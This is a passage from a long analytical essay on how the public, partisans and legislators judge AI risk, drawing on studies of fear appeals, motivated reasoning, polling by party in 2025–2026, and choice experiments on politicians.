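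PauseAI's best evidence is a comment by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who began warning about its dangers late in his career. Asked why he had not worried earlier, Bengio said it was hard for his ego to accept that decades of work might be dangerous, and that he probably hadn't wanted to think about it. His admission is stronger evidence than a guess about other people's motives. But people often explain their own past thinking badly, and Bengio had an unusually large stake in whether AI was dangerous, since most members of the public have never worked on building it.

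Denial is a tempting explanation for campaigners because almost any response seems to confirm it, whether someone laughs or calmly gives reasons for doubt. PauseAI itself mentions an ordinary reason for scepticism, that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. Someone who doubts AI risk because of those false alarms may be mistaken, but is not necessarily avoiding an uncomfortable conclusion.

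Most Americans say they are concerned about AI and human survival. Resignation fits this polling better than denial, which should at least lower stated concern. Resigned people accept that the danger is real but see no point in acting, so their concern can be high and their engagement low. PauseAI also recognises this feeling and compares it to a cancer diagnosis.

In *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) interviewed 13 people in Switzerland about the risks of AI, including job losses, misuse of personal data and manipulation. They expected participants to deny these risks. Most participants instead recognised them but felt powerless, and one asked, "Why expend the effort?"

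Meier and colleagues also found a few signs of optimism about people's own work. One participant expected AI to be mainly a benefit and not a significant risk, and the researchers classed this as optimism bias. The expectation may have been correct for that person's job, but the researchers couldn't tell because they had no measure of the real risk. They were just as quick to see confirmation bias in participants who were anxious about AI. Because the study used a convenience sample of 13 people and its questions were about everyday risks, it can't show how common resignation is or whether people feel it about extinction.

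### The Seismic Foundation's message test

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why warnings of extinction have failed to produce a mass movement. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The Seismic Foundation, where two of the four authors work, wants the public to pressure politicians over AI. Its strategy is to start with harms people already care about, and hope that the resulting rules, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, will also help prevent a catastrophe.

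To choose its themes, the foundation surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. It wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages at random, and so saw each message about three times. For each question, respondents picked the message that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one that would make them least likely to. This method, maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them give every message a high score.

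Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction had the lowest average. According to the paper's summary, extinction came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test measured preferences between messages, so it can't show that any of them would work. Even the message that came last could persuade many people. The test also didn't measure actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. The foundation's focus groups give a reason to doubt that the winning theme would lead to political action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

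Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One unpopular message, in which a speaker describes AI as a good therapist that made them doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. The other two mental health messages were chosen as best and worst about equally often. A better message about extinction or a worse one about jobs might likewise have changed the average for its theme.

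Even if extinction really is the weakest theme, the reason may not be that people avoid reminders of death. If it were, messages about weapons of mass destruction should also have done badly, but they ranked in the middle. Focus group participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. These deaths seem to have drawn people towards the subject of children and AI. Online searches for AI regulation also rose after the 2025 suicide reports, apparently for the same reason.

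Nuclear war raises the same difficulty. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, as a success in getting the public involved. They explain this exception by noting that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That is sensible, but it makes familiarity the deciding factor. If people respond to a deadly danger when it is familiar, their reluctance to think about death adds little to explaining why they don't respond to an unfamiliar one.

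The paper acknowledges that it applies terror management theory to AI by inference, without direct experimental evidence. Its results also fit simpler explanations. Respondents may have thought that extinction was unlikely, or that a petition could protect jobs or children but not save humanity.

### Frightening messages and feasible actions

*Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined the results of 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants, mostly on health subjects such as smoking and cancer screening. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who got the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. If these messages made people defensive, they should often have backfired.

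The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something about the danger (0.43 against 0.21). Messages without such advice still helped a little, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired. This is fairly strong evidence that people don't generally shut out frightening information. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a smoker can picture lung cancer, knows that it kills people and can lower the risk by quitting.

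The psychologist Kim Witte explained in 1992 why advice might matter so much. People first judge whether a threat is serious and could affect them. If so, they ask whether any action would work and whether they could take it. They deal with the danger if they answer yes to both, but otherwise they can only deal with their fear, for example by deciding that the warning was exaggerated. The meta-analysis supports the claim that advice helps, but not that fear without advice makes matters worse.

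A much older experiment shows how practical the advice may need to be. For *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation Upon Attitudes and Behavior* (1965), Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some more frightening than others. Some students also received a campus map showing the health centre and were asked to plan when they would go. About 28% of these students got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those who only read a booklet. The more frightening booklets made students say they were keener on vaccination, but did not increase the number who got vaccinated.

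Nothing a person can do protects them from extinction by AI the way a tetanus injection protects them from tetanus. Most people can spend ten minutes writing to a member of Congress, but they may reasonably doubt that it works. PauseAI suggests letters, protests and donations and says that these have a real impact, but gives no evidence.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 on messages about AI have mostly measured opinions. In the Zurich headline experiments, people who read about AI catastrophe became more afraid of it, which suggests they were not shutting the thought out. Meier and colleagues showed 13 participants an alarming scenario, such as a blackout caused by an AI system meant to solve an energy shortage. Average agreement that AI companies need stricter regulation rose from 8.25 to 9.42 on a ten-point scale, and was still 9.33 after participants read a related newspaper headline. Average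 agreement that AI is good for humanity fell from 4.67 to 3.33, then rose slightly to 3.67.

There was no control group, and people who have just read about a disaster may feel that an interviewer expects them to favour regulation. Still, neither study shows the defensive reaction that campaigners fear. No published experiment appears to have combined a warning about human extinction from AI with a feasible action and counted how many people took it. Such an experiment could have half the participants read about extinction and the other half about jobs, then give half of each group a ready-made letter to their representative. If the letter increased action more in the extinction group than in the jobs group, feeling powerless would be a large part of the problem. If few people sent the letter even then, campaigners would need another explanation, perhaps that people doubt extinction is likely.

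### Rewards for alarm

A person can have reasons to want AI to be dangerous, although campaigners usually describe calm as the comfortable position. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed how easily a stake can influence judgement in either direction. Pairs of participants read the evidence from a real lawsuit over a road accident, one as the injured person and the other as the defendant. Each predicted how much a judge would award, up to $100,000, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

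When participants learned their role before reading the evidence, the injured side predicted an award $18,555 higher than the defendants did. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was $6,936. Having a side seems to have changed how participants read the evidence, even though they would earn more by judging it correctly. The researchers assigned the roles at random, so differences in temperament or prior knowledge are unlikely to explain the gap.

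Many people read most of the evidence about AI risk after taking a side. An engineer at an AI company stands to lose a salary, shares and the respect of colleagues by deciding that the work is too dangerous. Someone at an AI safety organisation may depend on donors who believe in the danger, and an author may sell more books by predicting disaster. People who are alarmed about AI may also gain friends and a sense of doing the most important work in the world.

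PauseAI rejects the charge that warnings about extinction are hype. It points out that many of the scientists involved have nothing to gain and that AI companies were almost silent about the danger until May 2023. It also reports that some researchers feared that admitting their worry would hurt their careers. These are good replies to the claim that warnings are a marketing trick, but they do less to rule out bias, because sincere people can be influenced by attention and belonging, not only by money. Voicing alarm has also probably become less risky for researchers as more prominent scientists have spoken out.

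Rewards can also influence beliefs about AI and jobs. Berkowitz mentions an August survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. Some of them were surely right. But an applicant may find it easier to blame AI than a poor interview, and a manager may prefer telling staff that AI has replaced them to admitting that sales are falling. Such explanations would protect their self-respect while making AI look like a bigger threat to jobs than it is.

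Even a belief as unpleasant as expecting everyone to die can be hard to give up. PauseAI's page includes its author's own account of stress and anxiety. Bengio found it hard to accept that the danger was large, and a campaigner who left a career to prevent extinction, and whose friends did the same, might find it just as hard to accept that the danger was small.

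## Party loyalty and views of technological risk

Identity-protective cognition means judging evidence so as to stay in line with one's social or political group. A belief held for this reason can be unpleasant, because the reward is good standing in the group. Someone whose friends all expect an AI catastrophe may find the idea terrifying and still judge the evidence for it leniently, because doubting it aloud would be awkward. Someone whose friends think the danger is hype has the same reason to judge the sceptics' arguments leniently.

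Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has argued that adopting the views of one's political group can be sensible for the individual. A rancher who is wrong about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, because one person's vote and truck make so little difference, but disagreeing with the neighbours about it may do the rancher real harm. A false belief can therefore be harmless to its holder, although a country where many people hold such beliefs may choose bad policies. The tendency is still a bias when judged by accuracy. The argument also applies to an ordinary person's opinion about AI, but not to someone who runs an AI company, whose mistakes could matter a great deal.

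### Nanotechnology and climate change

Kahan and colleagues sort people by cultural outlook instead of party. Hierarchical individualists accept differences in rank and want the government to leave people alone. Egalitarian communitarians want more equality and think society should look after its members. Kahan expects hierarchical individualists to play down the dangers of industry, since admitting them invites restrictions on business. He expects egalitarian communitarians to play up those dangers.

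Kahan and colleagues tested this on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a near-molecular scale, because the subject had no established sides. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) reports an experiment with 1,862 Americans, about 80% of whom had heard little or nothing about it. Some received no information about its risks and benefits, while others read a short, balanced account of both. Without the account, about 61% of each cultural group thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who read it, the researchers estimated that 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians thought so.

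In the experiment, information about nanotechnology divided people's opinions. Some commentators had concluded that the public would come to like nanotechnology as it learned more, because polls found that people who knew more about it liked it more. But people who already liked technology had probably both read more about nanotechnology and approved of it more. The deliberative polls on AI could hide a similar split, because organisers mostly reported the average change in participants' views.

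Climate change already divided Americans when Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 of them for *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*. Those who understood more science worried very slightly less about climate change. They should have worried more if people underrate climate change because they don't understand science. Kahan gives the correlation as 0.09 in a post for his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, so scientific ability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in concern (0.09² ≈ 0.008). Less concerned people correctly answered an average of 12.6 of the 22 science and numeracy questions, and more concerned people answered 12.3.

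The small average hid a larger difference between the cultural groups, which was widest among people who scored highest on science and numeracy. Kahan and colleagues inferred that these people use their ability to defend their group's position. However, the survey measured everything at once, and people who score well on science tests probably also follow politics more closely, so they may just know better which position their side takes.

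### The "lazy or biased" dispute

A later experiment seemed to catch people misusing their ability. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and two colleagues gave 1,111 Americans results like these and asked whether a new skin cream helped with a rash:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

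People who didn't use the cream were more likely to get better (107 of 128, or 84%) than those who did (223 of 298, or 75%). The cream looks effective because the largest number, 223, is the number of users who got better. Other participants saw the same kind of numbers presented as increases or decreases in crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns.

People were more likely to read the gun figures correctly when the right answer suited their politics. This advantage was 25 percentage points among people who were poor with numbers and 45 among those who were good with them. The researchers thought that numerate people accepted the tempting answer unless they disliked it, in which case they did the division.

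The finding that numerate people are more likely to misread figures to suit their party has not held up well. In *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" Are Greatly Exaggerated* (2017), Kahan and Peters dismissed an early failed replication, partly because the study was small. That objection is weaker against later studies. Emil Persson and colleagues published a larger, preregistered replication in 2021 and found no clear sign that numerate people were more biased. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reached a similar result in *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample* (2023). People may still misread figures in this way, but there is now much less reason to think that the most numerate are the most prone to it.

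Gordon Pennycook and Rand had already argued that people more often go wrong because they think too little. For *Lazy, Not Biased* (2019), they had 3,446 people judge whether true and false news headlines were accurate. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the false ones flattered their own party. If people mainly used reasoning to defend their party, those who scored higher should have been worse at rejecting these headlines.

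The psychologist Bertram Gawronski replied in 2021 that Pennycook and Rand had measured how well readers tell true headlines from false ones, which is different from party bias. Suppose a reader believes 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones when they suit the reader's party, and 50% and 10% when they don't. The gap between true and false is 40 points in both cases, so the reader distinguishes them equally well, but the reader is still 20 points more likely to believe a headline that suits the party. Pennycook and Rand answered that readers were no worse at spotting false headlines that suited their party. They added that members of different parties know different things, which could make headlines that suit their party look more plausible to them without any bias. Both sides accept that people are more likely to believe news that suits their party, but they disagree about why, and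 about how much it matters if people can still spot falsehoods.

### When prior beliefs look like bias

In *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand apply the point about knowledge to most experiments of this kind. Democrats and Republicans differ in their prior beliefs as well as their loyalties, and prior beliefs can reasonably affect how much anyone trusts new evidence.

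Suppose two people each think there is a 50% chance that a research institute is reliable. If it is, its conclusions are always right, and if it isn't, they are no better than a coin toss. The institute announces that AI is safe. For someone who was 90% sure that AI is dangerous, the chance that the institute is reliable should fall to about 17%:

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17

For someone who was 90% sure that AI is safe, the same calculation with 0.9 in place of 0.1 gives about 64%. Both people have followed the rules of probability, though a psychologist might see two partisans, one dismissing unwelcome evidence and the other uncritically accepting welcome evidence.

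Kahan would call it confirmation bias when people weigh evidence by what they already believe, and he adds that group loyalty may have produced those beliefs. The nanotechnology experiment is also harder to explain through earlier beliefs, since few participants had any about nanotechnology. But they did have beliefs about industry, and someone who thinks companies usually hide dangers could reasonably draw a more pessimistic conclusion from a balanced account.

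Experimenters can separate loyalty from belief by keeping a policy the same and changing who supports it. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used the fact that Donald Trump had taken both sides on many issues. They told some respondents that Trump held the liberal position on an issue such as the minimum wage, and told others that he held the conservative one. Republicans tended to move towards whichever position they were told was Trump's, especially strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics.

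People who follow a party leader can still be persuaded by arguments against the leader's position. Tappin, Adam Berinsky and Rand gave 4,531 Americans messages on 24 policy issues, sometimes adding that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed. They report in *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues* (2023) that the leader's view often had more influence than the argument, but that the argument was about as persuasive as when the leader's view wasn't mentioned. People seemed to treat the two as separate pieces of information.

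### Democrats and Republicans on AI

American opinion on AI did not split clearly by party in 2025. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In previous years, Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats. A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found the parties just as close on whether AI is at least somewhat risky for society.

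Polls from September and October 2026 show larger gaps. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, breaks down the late-September AP-NORC poll by party. *Trump and AI* (2026) is a mid-September online poll of 1,007 likely voters. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended in early October.

| When | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
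|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| Early May 2026 | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | YouGov |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | YouGov |
| July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| 15–16 September 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
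| 18–21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| Early October 2026 | Government should regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% | International Business Times |

Some of the variation comes from differences in the questions. Someone who thinks AI is somewhat risky and someone who thinks it is very risky give the same answer in the Wisconsin survey but different ones in YouGov's September poll. The parties may therefore agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about how dangerous it is.

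Democrats and Republicans also agree on much of what the government should do. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties said it was very important to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. An Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey from February and March found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The parties differ more on priorities that already divided them, such as the environment and competition with other countries. A Politico poll covered in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) found that Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep America's lead.

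People's trust in the government to regulate AI seems to depend partly on which party controls the White House. By February 2026, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Bullock and colleagues found in 2023 that people who trusted the government were more likely to support AI regulation. That link probably does not explain the difference between the parties in 2026, because Democrats are keener on regulation despite their greater doubts about the government.

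Voters do not yet see either party as the party of AI safety or of AI development, which makes it hard for them to follow a party line on AI. In an NBC News poll from March, reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), 20% of voters thought Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% thought Democrats were. Both figures were lower than for any other issue in the poll. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic one. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of each party's supporters in the AP-NORC poll trusted their own party more on AI.

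Experiments that attach a party or leader to an AI policy are hard to find. YouGov came close in its poll of 29 May to 1 June, when it asked Americans whether they agreed with five statements from Pope Leo XIV and well-known figures in AI, without naming the speakers. 54% agreed with Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI will change jobs as earlier technologies did, but only 22% agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence. People who liked the pope and people who disliked him agreed with his statements about equally often. YouGov could have measured the effect of the names by showing them to a random half of respondents and comparing the two halves.

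### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

Trump's changing statements about AI offer a rough natural version of Barber and Pope's experiment. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September 2026 Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". That month he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. Reuters reported in early November that Trump had said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

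If Republican voters take their views of AI from Trump, the share of them worried about it should have been lower in late September than before. In November, their support should have risen for mild rules but not for strict ones. Democrats might have moved the other way, since people can also reject a view because an opponent holds it.

The figures on the pace of AI fit the first prediction. The share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast fell from 66% around 1 June to 54% in late September, and the gap between the parties grew from 5 points to 22. Among Democrats, the September figure was 76%, within the range of their answers in May and June, so there is little sign that they reacted against Trump. The drop among Republicans is probably too large to be chance, but YouGov took the earlier poll and AP-NORC the later one, with different samples and wording. The polls were also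 nearly four months apart, and Republicans may have changed their minds before Trump spoke. Pew's 2025 survey found the parties about equally concerned, after years in which Republicans had been more concerned, which suggests that their relative positions had been shifting for some time.

Answers to policy questions fit this pattern less well. One or two days after the "hoax" remark, 73% of Republicans in *Trump and AI* still put safety ahead of innovation. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy; 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. Few voters may have heard the remark by then. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll two to three weeks later, though, 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation, and a third thought the administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待*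 (2026).

Even that poll doesn't measure the effect of the "hoax" remark alone. Shortly before or during the poll, Trump announced that several large AI developers would follow voluntary safety principles, including independent audits, so Republicans who wanted stricter rules might have thought he was moving towards their view. Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, also called for federal action, as did the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, so Republicans could support regulation and still agree with someone on their own side.

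There is less evidence for November. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month, 26% of registered voters approved of Trump's handling of AI and 56% disapproved, but a figure for all voters cannot show whether Republicans' views of regulation followed Trump's. Pollsters could find out by asking the same respondents September's questions again, and asking which of the statements they had heard. If Republicans' views do follow Trump's, those who had heard only the "hoax" remark should differ from those who had also heard him accept guardrails.

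If people shifted towards Trump's view, loyalty might not be the reason. Some may follow him because they assume a president gets secret briefings and knows more than they do. An experimenter could tell some participants that Trump's view came from a briefing and others that it was a guess. If people were mainly relying on his knowledge, the guess should influence them much less. The experimenter could also tell a random half that other members of their party would see their answers. If people were protecting their standing in the party, this half should move further towards Trump's view.

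### How AI could become a party issue

Americans' views of climate change became more divided by party between 1997 and 2008. In *A Widening Gap* (2008), Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright traced answers to the same Gallup question over that period. In 1997, roughly half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

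Evidence of a comparable change in views of AI would have to come from one pollster asking the same question over several years. It would also have to show a partisan gap over the danger itself, not just the remedy. Republicans have long been warier of regulation, so a 19-point gap on stricter rules for AI could exist even if both parties thought catastrophe equally likely. YouGov's 24-point gap on how serious the risks are is more worrying, and repeating that question in 2027 would show whether it lasts.

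Another sign would be a wider partisan gap among people who know more about AI, as Kahan and colleagues found for climate change. At present, a well-informed Republican can find prominent allies on either side of the argument. If party leaders settled on opposing positions, the people who follow politics most closely would learn of it first, and their views would probably diverge before everyone else's.

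Environmental politics is one way that views of AI could come to divide along existing party lines. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Democrats but only 43% of Republicans supported limits on building data centers. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, reports a 13-point party gap in environmental concern about AI, the smallest gap for any industry it covered. If most political argument about AI came to concern electricity and pollution, Republicans might start to hear any warning about AI, including warnings about losing control of it, as an environmentalist's warning. Democrats might accept weak evidence of catastrophe for the same reason.

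Any partisan gap in polls about AI risk may partly reflect people showing loyalty to their party rather than saying what they believe. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015) that Democrats and Republicans gave less partisan answers about the state of the economy when they could earn money for accuracy. Pollsters can't pay people for being right about extinction, but they could pay for accurate forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do within a year. If Democrats' and Republicans' forecasts moved closer when they were paid for accuracy, their real beliefs about AI would be closer than their poll answers.

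## How legislators and officials judge AI risk

Only legislators and officials can make AI companies meet safety standards. They might be less prone to bias than the public, because they weigh unfamiliar evidence for a living and have staff to check it, or more prone, because politics rewards people who sound certain and stick to their position. Political scientists have tested this by giving sitting politicians and ordinary citizens the same problems, but few of those problems were about AI.

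### Choice experiments on sitting politicians

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, put decision problems to members of parliaments in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to citizens of the same countries. One was Tversky and Kahneman's problem about 600 patients, which 154 politicians answered. Larger groups answered the others. The study's *Supporting Materials* give the results:

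| Problem | Answer | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 patients, outcomes described as lives saved | Chose the gamble | 41% | 36% |
| 600 patients, outcomes described as deaths | Chose the gamble | 80% | 71% |
| Two economic plans, one of them current policy | Chose current policy | 67% | 64% |
| A loan programme that has lost money | Voted to extend it | 84% | 71% |
| $10 million for a community centre in six months, or more in two years | Average sum for which they would wait | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

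Politicians' experience did not visibly reduce their susceptibility to framing. Describing the outcomes as deaths raised support for the gamble by 39 percentage points among politicians and 35 among citizens.

One economic plan offered 3% growth with a 3% deficit and the other 5% growth with a 5% deficit, and the researchers chose at random which to call current policy. Among politicians, 69% picked the 3% plan when it was called current policy, but only 34% did when the 5% plan was. The label therefore raised support for the 3% plan by 35 points among politicians, compared with 28 points among citizens. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians stick to existing policy more than other people do, but overall 67% of politicians and 64% of citizens chose current policy, a gap small enough to be chance. The evidence is clearer that both groups favoured a plan just because it was presented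 as current policy.

The loan programme produced the largest difference between politicians and citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret it as a tendency to keep investing in something because of what it has already cost. However, participants also read a forecast from government officials that another $100 million would earn itself back and recover the whole loss, which gave anyone who believed it a good reason to vote for the extension. Politicians were also no keener to extend the programme when it had lost $200 million than when it had lost $50 million (81% against 86%), so they may have trusted the officials more than citizens did.

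Politicians were about as patient as citizens, and mentioning an election made no clear difference to how long they would wait. They also answered more consistently. After the researchers removed people whose answers about the community centre contradicted each other, 211 of 300 politicians (70%) and 1,538 of 3,083 citizens (50%) remained.

### Danish councillors and unwelcome figures

In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues tested whether politicians misread evidence that conflicts with their views. They emailed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark in 2014, and 954 took part. The task resembled Kahan's skin cream problem. Some councillors saw how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two schools, and had to work out that one satisfied 84% of parents and the other 75%. Others did the same for road maintenance.

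About three-quarters of councillors picked the better supplier when the suppliers had neutral names such as "school A". When the suppliers were labelled "public" and "private" instead, the councillors' answers depended on their politics. Among those with the strongest views on whether companies should run public services, an estimated 84% to 98% answered correctly when the figures supported their view, and 38% to 61% when they didn't. The bias was of similar size in a sample of 1,006 Danish citizens.

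In another experiment, giving councillors more evidence did not help. Each saw one, three or five sets of figures on patients' recovery after injuries, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider did better, the gap in correct answers between supporters of private and public services grew from 28 points with one set to 50 points with five. This was mainly because councillors who liked the conclusion became better at spotting it, while those who disliked it improved very little.

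Some of these answers may reflect earlier knowledge of private schools rather than bias, but the researchers asked only which supplier did better in the figures shown. Christensen and Moynihan tested another possible remedy in Denmark, which was to make politicians justify their evaluations. Those who had to do so relied more on their existing attitudes and less on the figures.

Councillors had argued about private contractors for years. Fewer legislators have a settled position on AI, so their attitudes should distort their reading of AI evidence less, at least until their parties take sides.

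### Emails to 7,300 state legislators

The largest experiment on policymakers and AI tested what gets their attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. The messages either told a story, gave expert information with a fact sheet, or only described the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one about technological competition and the other about ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024).

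All the emails invited legislators to an online seminar. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the material, registered or attended. Compared with emails that only described the think tank, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 50 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, 64 would have responded to expert information and 67 to a story. The difference between stories and information was small enough that it could be due to chance, and messages about ethics did as well as messages about competition.

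The experiment gives little sign that legislators respond mostly to vivid examples, since stories did not clearly draw more attention than fact sheets. But it measured attention, not judgement. An aide may have done the clicking, and a legislator who opens a story about a wrongful arrest may still assess the risk of such errors sensibly. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, so some offices probably ignored the emails for lack of time.

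Getting legislators' attention is also easier than changing their positions. *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) reports four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and finds no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' public positions. Adam Zelizer is more optimistic. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, he described briefing about 75 legislators in a Southern state on real bills, with 16 briefings assigned at random. Legislators follow better-informed colleagues, so a briefing that persuades a few can influence many. Relying on colleagues is a sensible way to divide up work, but it means that a legislature's view of AI may depend on a handful of members.

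### What policymakers say about AI

Schiff and Schiff followed their emails with a survey of state legislators, reported in Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). Of those who responded, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties. When asked to choose between two statements, 73% agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, while the rest agreed that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. But only 129 of 7,355 legislators responded, and they were probably unusually interested in AI. They also responded in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

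*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, one before and one after ChatGPT's release. Most local policymakers supported government oversight in general. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but a majority of them supported it by the second survey. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. In Britain, a YouGov survey for the research network Appraise, *MP survey 2023* (2023), found that 44% of MPs were optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society.

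A more recent poll found legislators fairly relaxed about AI. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports an anonymous March survey answered by 40 Ohio legislators. Only 10% thought of AI mainly as a threat to jobs, and 3% said people should avoid it. 73% of Democrats wanted the federal government to regulate AI, while Republicans preferred the states (40%) to the federal government (28%). The percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 8% of Republicans who wanted no regulation were two people.

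None of these surveys reports how likely legislators think an AI catastrophe is, so nobody can compare their estimates with those of experts or the public. Their reactions to a public warning give a rough idea of their views. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several current employees agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Proposals included a compulsory off switch and a ban on superintelligence. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent, and the House had four working days left before the election.

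One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. Distrusting extreme predictions could be a useful rule of thumb, since most predictions of doom have failed, or a way to dismiss a warning without examining it. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI because otherwise their staff would waste time learning the subject. Delegating that work is often reasonable, but a legislator who dismisses a warning before anyone has studied it is relying on a first impression.

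Legislators have acted on other AI risks. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Congress had stalled while states passed laws on chatbots, employers' use of AI and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted more than 100 bills on companion chatbots that year. Fourteen states passed such laws, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Young people's suicides had made the danger of these chatbots easy to imagine, as the availability heuristic would predict. A single state can also do something about this danger.

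### Status quo bias and omission bias

Status quo bias is a preference for an option just because it is already in place. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named it in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They asked some students to imagine inheriting cash and choosing how to invest it. Others imagined inheriting money already in one of the investments, and read that moving it would cost almost nothing. Students chose an investment more often when their money was already in it.

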